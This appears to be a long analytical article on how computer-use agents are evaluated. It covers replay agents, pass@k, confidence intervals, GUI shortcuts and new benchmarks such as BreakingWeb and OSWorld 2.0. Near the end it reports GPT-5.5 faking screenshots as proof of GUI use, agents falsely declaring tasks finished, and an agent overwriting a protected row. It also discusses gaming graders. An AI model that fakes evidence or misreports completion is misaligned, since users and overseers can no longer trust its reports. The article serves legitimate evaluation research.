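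These repairs make the benchmark fairer but old and new scores harder to compare. Epoch AI found that the developers had changed about another 10% of the task instructions since the big update of July 2025. If one of those tasks used to be impossible, fixing it raises scores even though no agent has improved.

On a fully live benchmark, researchers often decide for themselves which tasks still work. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 by dropping 48 that earlier researchers had treated as impossible, 43 on a dictionary site that blocked their browser and 16 with outdated wording. One of their agents scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the reduced one, even though they chose the deletions without looking at which tasks it had solved. The judge had passed the agent on 17 of the 107 deleted tasks, so some of those tasks were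 either possible after all or wrongly graded. The same agent's score on Online-Mind2Web rose only from 25.7% to 26.1% when they removed 20 of the benchmark's 300 tasks.

Reference answers go out of date too. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent tested on 100 tasks on live websites. For 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the website or relied on a different definition of the quantity in question, and the researchers could not reach another 16 sites from their network. They suggest that developers store a dated screenshot with each answer, so that later testers can tell whether the agent or the answer key is wrong.

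Benchmark developers can limit this drift, but doing so has drawbacks. *CAP* (2026) describes a live-web benchmark whose tasks were each written and tested within about a week, and it advises testers to publish the date of every score. Xue and colleagues have promised to replace expired Online-Mind2Web tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may cover different tasks. Another approach is to ask only questions whose answers never change, which excludes today's prices, next week's flights and much else that people use the web for.

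Live sites are also a poor way to test how an agent copes with change. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that major redesigns take a long time, and that a site's data changes along with its layout. A researcher would have to repeat the experiment for years and would still struggle to separate the effect of the new layout from that of the new data.

### What a frozen copy leaves out

Freezing a website removes these problems, but it also removes the pop-ups and other nuisances that make real sites harder. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to restore them in *WebForge*, using a team of AI agents to build small self-contained websites with deliberate pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Of the agents' 1,260 tasks, 934 passed a check in which another agent followed the intended solution in a real browser. This approach is cheap and repeatable, but each task still has one website that starts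 in one state.

Some developers freeze only what a person or an agent encountered while recording. Mind2Web's original version saved the pages along one route through a site, so an agent that tried a different route had no saved pages to visit. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on tools provided by online servers, similarly answers requests with recorded responses and returns an error for any request too different from those in the recording. An agent that finds a completely new solution therefore fails. The developers accept this because live servers would make scores depend on the day of the test.

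### A script that never looks at the screen

Researchers at Meta demonstrated a problem with frozen environments by building a "replay agent" that contains no AI model (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). They ran a leading model on a benchmark and saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from one successful run of each task. When a task came up again, a script repeated those actions in the same order, without receiving any screenshots. The script for a whole benchmark takes up about one megabyte.

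| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's score | Replay agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld the difference is half a point, or about two tasks, so it is really a tie. The lead on MobileWorld, a benchmark of Android phone tasks, is larger, at roughly eight tasks out of the 96 that the team ran. (It left out the other 105 because they were broken or its own systems couldn't run them reliably.)

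DigiWorld is the team's own benchmark, also for Android. It changes the data, appearance and starting screen between runs, so a recorded tap may land where a button used to be. The script still passed only a few tasks, mostly simple navigation such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

The replay agent did well on OSWorld even though some of its tasks use live websites. D'Oro and colleagues rate OSWorld as needing no live internet access, which contradicts Epoch AI's count. They also give MobileWorld full marks for isolation, although some of the 96 tasks they ran involve browsing the live web. A recording of the TripAdvisor task would presumably stop working once the page or the dates changed, but a blind script can evidently match a leading model even on a benchmark that isn't perfectly repeatable.

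### Why the replay agent's score equals pass@k

The script's success follows from a short piece of probability. Suppose a model completes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ each time it tries, and researchers let it try *k* times, each attempt independent of the others. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ. The chance that there is at least one success to record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ.

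Now assume that the task always starts in the same state and that the same actions always have the same effects. A recording that worked once will then always work, so the replay agent passes the task exactly when a successful recording exists. Averaging over all *N* tasks gives its expected score:

(1/*N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ].

This is also the model's pass@k, averaged over the tasks. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that reporting a model's pass@k on a frozen benchmark amounts to reporting the score of a script that can't observe its environment.

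A two-task benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model has a 0.5 chance of completing task A and a 0.2 chance of completing task B, and the researchers record five attempts at each.

| | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds on a single attempt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

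The model scores 35% on average, but a replay agent made from the model's own runs has an expected score of 82%. With 20 recorded attempts per task, the replay agent's expected score rises to 99%. If the model has some chance of solving every task, this score approaches 100% as the number of recorded attempts grows.

The replay agent, like the do-nothing agent, passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k equals its single-attempt score.

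The theorem also helps explain the measured scores. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded unpredictably on many OSWorld tasks, choosing the best of several runs would have given the script a much higher score than the model. The near-tie could mean that the model tended to pass or fail the same tasks each time, that the researchers had few runs to choose from, or that some recordings didn't replay properly. D'Oro and colleagues mention small mismatches caused by OSWorld's unreliability, but they don't say how many runs they chose from for each recording.

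### Pass@k and actions that can't be undone

Researchers originally used pass@k for code generation, where it makes sense. A programmer can ask a model for five versions of a function, test each one and keep the version that passes. The failed versions do no harm because the programmer can delete them.

An agent that acts on a computer usually has neither advantage. Suppose a user asks it to send $50 to Alice, and it sends the money to the wrong person twice before getting it right on the third attempt. Pass@3 counts this as a success, but the user has lost $100. A benchmark can hide the loss by restoring the environment after each attempt, which is impossible with a real bank account. Agent S3 ran every OSWorld task ten times, which is easy on a virtual machine.

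Pass@k can still be useful for agents. When a task only involves looking something up, a few failed searches do little harm, provided the user can recognise the right answer. Developers can also learn from the gap between pass@k and the single-attempt score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a large gap means a model can find solutions but doesn't find them consistently, and that further training might make those solutions more common. The gap doesn't predict how much the training would help, though.

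Pass@k is also easy to misread when it comes from only a few runs. The usual estimate is zero if no attempt succeeded, but the model's real chance of success may be higher. In the example above, the model would fail task B five times in a row about a third of the time.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be very large for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business tasks in which agents change records, with 20 attempts at each task. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), but only 17.6% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. The choice of measure also affects rankings. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20. For an agent that processes invoices unattended, pass^20 matters much more than pass@20.

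Agents show the same kind of inconsistency across repeated runs of OSWorld. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to unclear instructions and partly to agents choosing different approaches from one run to the next. It recommends letting agents ask the user for clarification, and favouring approaches that work consistently over ones that work occasionally.

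### Have real models memorised anything?

The obvious objection to the replay experiment is that the script was given a recording of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had no recording, as far as anyone knows, and had to work from screenshots. In a conference talk on the research, AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), the lead researcher called the result "weird but maybe trivial".

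D'Oro and colleagues reply that their demonstration is "purposely extreme". They argue that a frozen benchmark can't distinguish a model that understands the screen from one that saw the right sequence of actions during training, so a rising score could reflect either. They accept that OSWorld's tasks test real abilities, and they don't claim to have caught a model memorising tasks.

Models could plausibly see those sequences during training. OSWorld's tasks are public, and XLANG Lab publishes the trajectories of agents it tests for its leaderboard. A developer collecting training data from the web could pick up successful runs without meaning to. But the replay scores don't show how often this happens or how much it helps. D'Oro and colleagues go too far when they say that static benchmarks "largely" measure whether an agent knows the right sequence. Their own model scored 45.7% on DigiWorld,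 where the script got 6.9%, so it was clearly using what it saw on screen. Its lower score on DigiWorld than on OSWorld doesn't show memorisation either, because the two benchmarks have different tasks.

A better test is to change the environment while keeping the task the same. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this with phone agents, taking apps from AndroidWorld, a widely used benchmark, and adding 41 others that do the same jobs. For example, an agent might have to set an alarm for 6 p.m. in several clock apps. Eleven agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones.

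Memorised solutions are probably not the main reason for that drop. About half of the task types came from AndroidWorld, and the researchers wrote the rest. If agents had memorised AndroidWorld's solutions, switching apps should have hurt them more on the old tasks. But across all 13 agents in the study, success fell by 13.3 points on the old tasks and 13.8 on the new ones.

Familiarity with the original apps fits these results better. An agent may have learned where the buttons are in AndroidWorld's calendar app without having learned any particular task. The new apps could also be harder to use. Tran and colleagues checked that a person could finish every task in every app, but did not measure whether people found the apps equally easy. Either way, an agent's score in one calendar app is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

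*OpenApps* (2025) describes six simple apps whose appearance and content researchers can alter. Agents' results were fairly stable across repeated tests of one version of an app, but could differ drastically between versions. Running the same frozen task many times would miss this variation.

### DigiWorld and its five design principles

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for environments, which they call PRISM:

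- Privileged verification: the grader reads the system's internal records, such as a payments database, instead of judging from screenshots.
- Realistic environments: the apps look and behave like the ones people use.
- Integrity-checked configurations: software checks that every version of a task is possible, makes sense and isn't already complete.
- Sandboxed execution: the environment needs nothing from outside and can return to any chosen starting state.
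- Multifactorial variability: several things change independently, including the data and the appearance.

DigiWorld applies them to 15 Android apps that the team built for banking, messaging, food delivery and other everyday uses. It has 387 task templates, such as "send this amount to this person". The software can change the amount and the person, load different contacts and past payments, switch the colour theme, or start the agent on another screen. Most of these have around ten options, giving more than 3.2 million combinations.

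Nobody could check that many combinations by hand, and random ones often make no sense. The account might hold less money than the user wants to send, or the recipient might not exist. DigiWorld's software rejects such cases before any agent is tested on them. It also runs the grader on the untouched starting state and discards the combination if the grader reports a pass. The same check on τ-bench would have flagged the airline tasks that a do-nothing agent passed, but it would also have discarded legitimate tests of whether an agent refuses a request.

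None of the ten existing benchmarks the team rated satisfies all five principles. OSWorld has no systematic variation, and WebVoyager meets only the realism principle. The team gives DigiWorld full marks, which seems generous. OpenApps loses marks on realism because its apps are purpose-built and don't copy real products, but DigiWorld's apps are also purpose-built.

D'Oro and colleagues recommend sampling the combinations, with 20 runs for each template. Testing one model this way takes 7,740 runs, about 21 times as many as one pass through OSWorld, but only a few hours if they run in parallel. Building the apps and the checking software probably takes more effort, and developers would need to do it again for desktops and websites. The team argues that using one fixed version is still not worth the effort it saves, because a thousand runs would measure very precisely how an agent performs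 on that version, which few people want to know.

Variation also lets researchers measure which changes affect an agent's performance. When only the colour theme changed, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate moved up or down by an average of 16 points. This is weak evidence that the theme affects performance. Much of the movement is probably luck, because a success rate based on a handful of runs varies even when nothing changes. When calibrating their simulations, the researchers found that success rates for different versions of the same task had a standard deviation of about 19 points. They attributed almost all of this variation to chance and estimated that the true success rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points.

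### Why many confidence intervals are too narrow

A benchmark score is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval is supposed to show how far off it might be. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Many published scores have no interval. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often run each task once and report the result as the agent's success rate.

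The simplest confidence interval treats every run as an independent coin flip. For a score of 86% on OSWorld's 361 tasks, it gives a margin of roughly plus or minus 3.6 points. This is a reasonable start when each task has one run. But tasks in the same program tend to succeed or fail together, since an agent that can't find LibreOffice's menus will fail many spreadsheet tasks. The 361 tasks then give less information than 361 independent ones would, so the interval should be wider.

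Repeated runs make the mistake much worse. The business benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* has 507 tasks with 20 runs each, or 10,140 runs per model. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of them. Treating the runs as independent would give a margin of about one percentage point either way. But a twentieth attempt at one task adds little information about how the model would do on others. The researchers therefore resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together, and got an interval from 43.1% to 49.4%, which is more than three times as wide.

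D'Oro and colleagues extend this approach to benchmarks with several levels, using a method called a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a random sample of the task templates within each app, allowing repeats, then does the same for the versions of each task and the runs of each version, and recalculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the score could have differed with different tasks, versions and runs.

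They tested the method on simulated benchmarks, where the true score is known. Each had 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 versions of each template and three runs per version. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time actually did.

| What the interval allows for | Contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Luck in repeated runs | 17% |
| Luck and different versions of a task | 56% |
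| Luck, different versions and different tasks | 95% |

The narrowest intervals looked precise because each simulated experiment had 9,720 runs. But those runs came from only 120 templates, which differed a lot in difficulty.

Very small samples need a different correction. If an agent passes a task three times out of three, the textbook formula gives a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative from 1927, runs from about 44% to 100%. In the team's simulations with three runs per version, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

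How wide an interval should be depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only wants to predict the result of rerunning the same 361 OSWorld tasks can ignore the uncertainty about other tasks, and even the coin-flip margin may be too wide. A company deciding whether to let an agent work on its spreadsheets needs to account for that uncertainty. The hierarchical method gives the company a more realistic margin, but it treats the apps as fixed, so its intervals don't cover performance on unfamiliar apps. The 11-point drop that Tran and colleagues measured suggests that unfamiliar apps could matter more than all the random variation between runs.

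## Passing without the ability the benchmark names

An agent can complete a task honestly without using the ability people cite the benchmark to demonstrate. In OSWorld, one agent extracted subtitles with typed commands, and in WebVoyager, another completed tasks although it could only search Google. Both did what the user asked, but their passes are poor evidence that they can use menus or navigate websites.

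This differs from gaming the grader, where the agent gets a pass without doing the task. An agent that saved an empty file as subtitles.srt, and passed, would have gamed the subtitle task. It also differs from poor coverage, where no task in the benchmark calls for the ability in the first place. Developers can fix poor coverage by adding tasks, but to fix a shortcut they have to close it or describe the score differently. (τ-bench's do-nothing agent falls somewhere between a shortcut and a false pass.)

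### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

Epoch AI tried to count the OSWorld tasks that have shortcuts like this. One of the review's two authors went through all 361 commonly used tasks and noted whether an agent could complete each one with only a terminal, whether commands and Python scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had serious errors. The second author then gave an opinion on a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, but Epoch AI does not give the sample's size.

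About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In some of these, the user explicitly asks for the command line, for example to force LibreOffice Writer to quit after it freezes. Others don't specify a method. Many people would install an extension in VS Code, a code editor, by clicking through its menus, but a single typed command also works.

In a further 30%, the intended method is graphical but scripts can replace much of it. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in B1:E30 of an open spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. It has to find out which file is open, and might use the screen for that. It can then run a short Python script that fills the gaps in each column and saves the file. OSWorld's grader accepts this. Passing this way shows that the agent can write a loop, but gives almost no evidence of whether it can select cells or find a menu.

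These percentages describe what agents could do. Epoch AI did not measure how often they do it, but it did see agents using Python packages to edit spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4 installed two such packages although its harness had no tool for running code, which was possible because an agent that can click and type can open a terminal.

Epoch AI otherwise thought the tasks were realistic, though short. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only about 12% take more than 20. It also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, including graders that were too strict or too lax.

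### Guessing what the user meant

Many OSWorld instructions are ambiguous, and Epoch AI was surprised by how often working out the intended meaning was by far the hardest part of a task. One instruction begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and asks for different alignments on slides 4 and 5. The agent has to settle two questions before it touches anything:

1. "Align" could mean moving the box across the slide, or leaving the box where it is and aligning the text inside it.
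2. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a single group. "The first textbox" could mean the top box or everything in the group, or the user might want the whole group moved.

The expected answer is to align the text inside the top box. One Epoch AI author guessed this, while the other thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous. An agent that knows the presentation program perfectly could still fail by guessing differently, so its failure would be weak evidence about its GUI skills. The ambiguity can also help an agent that knows the conventions of slide design. The two authors found that the more familiar they were with the standards for slides, images or code, the less often an instruction seemed fatally ambiguous.

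People completed 72% of tasks, but some of those may still be ambiguous, because people often guess correctly. Ambiguity could therefore affect more than the 28% of tasks that Epoch AI suggests as a maximum. The human score is more useful as a limit on how many tasks are so unclear that nobody could guess the answer, though only a rough one, because the benchmark has changed since the students took it.

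XLANG Lab found similar problems during its 2025 repairs. For instance, "Fill all blank cells" left it unclear which cells to fill, and a request for a purple background did not specify the shade. The team made some instructions more precise and accepted more than one answer in other cases. A task about joining two data files doesn't specify what to do with the second file's header row, so the grader should pass every sensible choice.

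### Completing OSWorld without seeing the screen

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much of OSWorld requires the GUI. They ran GPT-5.5 on OSWorld in two setups with the same tasks, wording and environment. One agent saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and worked only through commands and code, including a programming interface for controlling the browser.

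The blind agent passed 79.1% and the agent with screenshots passed 77.3%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the blind agent needed about half as many steps.

| Programs | Blind agent passed | Screenshot agent passed | Blind agent's steps | Screenshot agent's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
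| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| Several programs | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The blind agent's biggest lead, in an image editor, was only about four tasks, and part of it may come from the grading. Li and colleagues replaced OSWorld's graders with a GPT-5.5 judge that could inspect the virtual machine and accept any method that achieved what the user wanted. The results therefore aren't comparable with leaderboard scores, and the official graders might have rejected some of the blind agent's work. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge could miss a correct refusal by the screenshot agent on an impossible task.

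Even so, 79% is far above the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI marked as needing little or no GUI use. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Epoch AI judged whether terminal commands and scripts could complete most of a task, while the blind agent could also control the browser through code. But the experiment makes Epoch AI's estimate look cautious. An OSWorld pass by itself is very weak evidence that an agent can use a graphical interface.

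The experiment doesn't show that agents that do well on OSWorld are bad with GUIs. The other agent passed 77% of the tasks with a mouse and keyboard. But it could also have opened a terminal, and we can't tell from the pass rate how often it did.

### How the harness changes what a score measures

Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard records whether each agent could run code and whether it received an accessibility tree. It also distinguishes a model working alone from one inside a framework. Xie and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website that a framework often uses one model to plan and another to find the right place to click. The entries below all had a limit of 100 steps.

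| Model | Framework | Could run code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | None | No | 23.0% |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | No | 51.0% |
| o3 | GTA1 | Yes | 53.1% |
| o3 | Agent S2.5 | No | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent S3, one run per task | Yes | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UiPath Screen Agent | No | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HIPPO Agent | Yes | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | VLAA-GUI | Yes | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | No | 72.1% |
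| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pointer Agent | Yes | 81.5% |

The leaderboard can't isolate the effect of running code, because the frameworks differ in too many other ways. With Sonnet 4.6, running code appears to add nine points, but the best framework for o3 could not run code, and with Opus 4.5 the frameworks that could came both first and last. It offers even less evidence about accessibility trees. Only one model on it used them, scoring 47.3%, and a later version without them scored 48.0%. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about earlier research on giving web agents extra tools, which they say often relied on small experiments and sometimes compared results from different settings.

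*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a small model trained to switch between clicking and commands. The model scored 16.8 points higher on OSWorld and took 57% fewer steps when it could use both than when it could use only the GUI. Its training included OSWorld's programs and favoured efficient switching, so an ordinary model might gain less.

Developers can also report how an agent reached its score. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) says that its agent, which the title calls a GUI agent, scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified and that 40.7% of its actions were typed commands. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, the share was 55.1%. Without those figures, a reader would probably assume that the agent had completed the tasks by clicking.

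Commands don't replace the GUI equally well in all software. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Some agents could use only the GUI. Others were told in their prompts to use ready-made commands for each program and not to write scripts that edited the files directly, but nothing else enforced this. Both groups had the same goals, starting states and graders. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the GUI but 24.3% through commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap.

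The commands were a large part of the problem. As supplied, they could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' individual checks. The best command-line agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed 48.2% of tasks with the original commands and 69.3% after the researchers added what was missing. They used the graders' requirements to decide what to add, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get. Still, the 21-point rise shows that a low score can reflect the tools as much as the model.

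Agents that write scripts don't always pass as many tasks as agents that use the GUI. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes a test on 343 tasks chosen because agents could reasonably attempt them either through the GUI or with commands and Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% through the GUI and fewer with commands and Python. The command-line version averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 for the GUI version.

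### BreakingWeb: changing the website to test one ability

Removing an interface shows only roughly which abilities an agent used. On an ordinary website, an agent that submits a form without checking that it worked gets the same pass as one that checks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these agents by changing the website.

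Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites modelled on services such as Gmail, Amazon and Booking. Each agent attempts every task twice, with the same instruction and conditions for passing, once on the normal site and once after a small change. The researchers make these changes to the site's content, the server's data, the network's responses and the page in the browser. Each change must be repeatable, realistic and possible to notice, and a competent user must be able to get around it. The researchers also label each change with the main ability needed to recover from it.

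The grader compares the site's database before and after the run. When the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it does nothing, marks only four, or marks all five plus an unrelated message.

Six agents that read pages as text passed between 17.9 and 27.6 points fewer tasks on the changed sites, with an average fall of 22.9 points. Averaging their results for each ability gives:

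| Main ability needed | Example of a change | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | A request fails with a temporary error | 33 |
| Verification | The page reports "Saved" but the server saved nothing | 33 |
| Grounding (finding the right target) | The shop lists near-identical products | 26 |
| Planning | The task has a hidden prerequisite | 16 |
| State tracking | Items in a list change order | 14 |
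| Patience | The site responds slowly | 10 |
| Exploration | The usual button is missing | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a task on the normal site that required returning an item to the shop. In another run, it submitted the return, got a false confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. In 75% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent similarly declared itself finished although a required change was missing.

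The table's labels don't separate the abilities cleanly. Yin and colleagues labelled the shop return as a test of backtracking, but by their own account Gemini failed because it didn't check the result. The two largest falls may therefore partly reflect the same weakness. The small fall for exploration is also misleading, because agents already did badly on those tasks on the normal sites, so their scores couldn't fall as far.

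Agents failed 70% of the runs in which a site falsely confirmed success, which made up about a sixth of the runs on changed sites. Real websites may rarely do this, but each agent's pass rate still fell by 10 to 19 points when the researchers removed the three most common types of change.

People's pass rate fell less than the agents' did. On a subset of 140 tasks, it fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when people immediately repeated the same task. Yin and colleagues emphasise the repeat attempts, which make the agents' drops look three to five times larger than people's. Comparing with people's first attempts is fairer, since the agents had no memory of an earlier attempt, and the average agent's drop was then a bit more than twice as large.

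BreakingWeb also shows that a harness can change which ability limits an agent. It reran three of the models in a harness that supplied only screenshots. Scores on the normal sites fell from 72.1% to 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 54.5% to 33.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 61.3% to 10.2% for GPT-5.4. On the changed sites, these agents most often failed by getting stuck, usually repeating one action. Teaching them to check their work would not help much until they could operate the page.

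GPT-5.4's 10.2% can't be a fair measure of how well it uses websites from screenshots, though. OpenAI reported that the same model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, also from screenshots alone. The tasks and grading differ, but such a large gap suggests the BreakingWeb harness suited the model badly.

### Should any route count?

One view is that a benchmark of computer use should reward any method that works. Users generally want a finished spreadsheet and don't care whether the agent clicked. Shi and colleagues point out that real computer work mixes clicking and terminal commands, and Epoch AI considers the terminal a legitimate part of using a computer. Commands are often faster, so a benchmark that banned them could rank a slow, clumsy agent above a better one.

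On this view, instructions should describe the result, and graders should accept every valid way of reaching it. XLANG Lab moved in this direction when it found agents solving tasks in ways it had not anticipated. In one case, its developers had marked changing VS Code's background as impossible, but agents did it with an extension. The resulting score measures how many computer tasks an agent can complete with the tools it was given, so developers should say whether the agent could run code, and preferably how much of its work it did that way.

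The opposing view is that if a company presents a score as evidence of GUI skill, the tasks must require the GUI. This matters most to users whose software can only be operated through a GUI. A hospital clerk's agent, for example, may have to use an old records program through a remote desktop, with no terminal and no files a script could edit. OSWorld's open-source programs are unusually easy to script, so success there could be a poor guide to success in the hospital.

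A requirement to use the GUI is hard to enforce. XLANG Lab added phrases such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions, but a grader that examines only the finished file can't tell whether the agent followed them. The developer could block the terminal or have a grader check the trajectory. Li and colleagues take the second approach in WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks are supposed to require both the GUI and commands. Agents with only one of the two passed at most 3.5% of the tasks, while the best agent with both in the same harness passed 35.1%. But the GUI-only agents failed partly because their screenshots filled up the model's memory, so their failures don't show that the tasks were impossible with the GUI alone.

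WeaveBench also shows how artificial such a requirement can be. In one task, an agent had to correct a list of desktop settings. It changed most of them with commands, which was quicker, and used the GUI mainly to take the screenshots required as proof. In another, the agent was supposed to use LibreOffice Writer's Navigator panel to reorder a document's sections. GPT-5.5 rewrote the file directly and faked the screenshots. Faking them was dishonest, but rewriting the file would have been a good solution if the user had asked only for the sections in a new order.

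For most purposes the first view is the better basis for a benchmark because it matches what users want, but it doesn't justify calling the result a GUI score. A developer who wants to report a GUI score could first run a blind agent, as Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent, and report results separately for the tasks the blind agent fails. On OSWorld that would leave about 75 of the 361 tasks, and some of those may be broken or hard for any agent.

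## Abilities that the tasks never call for

A benchmark's coverage is the degree to which its tasks call for the abilities that the real work needs. OSWorld has a gap in coverage because its agents have no way to ask the user a question. An agent could score 100% and we still wouldn't know whether it can tell when to ask. Testing a blind agent can't reveal this kind of gap, because it only shows which of the existing tasks don't need a GUI.

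Most gaps arise because developers make tasks short, repeatable and easy to grade:

| Ability | Why a typical task doesn't need it |
|---|---|
| Asking the user when information is missing | The instruction is supposed to contain everything |
| Noticing changes partway through | Little changes except through the agent's own actions |
| Recovering facts spread over several sources | Most tasks involve one program |
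| Checking one's own work | A short task in software that works properly offers few mistakes to catch |
| Obeying rules about what not to touch | The grader looks for the requested change and ignores most others |
| Succeeding every time | The score is an average, often from one run per task |

The gaps would do little harm if agents that do well on ordinary tasks nearly always had the missing abilities too. Several groups have built benchmarks that test whether they do.

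### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to cover several of these abilities at once. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. The agent works on a virtual machine with ordinary desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat.

In one workflow, the agent must submit a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guide to find the right account codes, matches receipts in the user's email with bank charges, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts the developers supplied for that task.

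The developers tagged each task with one or more of ten "challenge phenomena":

| Phenomenon | What the agent must do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Combine facts from several files, programs or messages | 46 |
| Visual-spatial precision | Get a layout or a shape exactly right | 45 |
| Implicit-state inference | Find out something the instruction doesn't state | 43 |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep track of many items at once | 43 |
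| Conflict disambiguation | Choose between outdated or contradictory records | 39 |
| Multimodal editing | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 |
| Tutorial following | Learn a procedure from a guide | 22 |
| Dynamic environment | React to messages that change the task | 10 |
| Streaming interaction | Click on things that keep moving | 6 |
| Proactive interaction | Ask the user | 6 |

The benchmark still has few tasks that test two of the abilities older benchmarks didn't cover. Only ten tasks change while the agent works, and only six require it to ask a question. An agent that failed all six could still complete 94% of the tasks, so a high score wouldn't show that it knows when to ask.

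The tasks may also be less typical of professional work than they look. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, interviewing people who do the work produced good tasks but cost too much to supply many.

After a run, the grader examines an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, such as whether the claim has the right amount. Code checks most of them, and LLM judges account for 11.5% of the total score. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, but the partial score gives credit for each one that does.

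Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Here it completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

Missing coverage doesn't explain the whole 63-point drop, because the new tasks are also far longer and have more ways to fail. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

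But some short tasks were hard too. XLANG Lab averaged five models' partial scores on each task that takes a person less than half an hour. Only 11% of these tasks were easy for the models (an average above 0.7), while 44% were hard (below 0.3). In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot. This failure is partly due to the harness, which gives the model only occasional still images.

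### How agents fail on long workflows

An agent that fails a task that changes partway through may have gone wrong long before the change. XLANG Lab therefore examined the runs of three models and recorded, for each difficulty tagged in a task, whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never encountered it. Agents could usually click and write code well enough, but they did worst where they had to find unstated facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting records or keep up with changes.

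In one purchase-order task, for example, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers again. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one person's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. In another task, an application for a student visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

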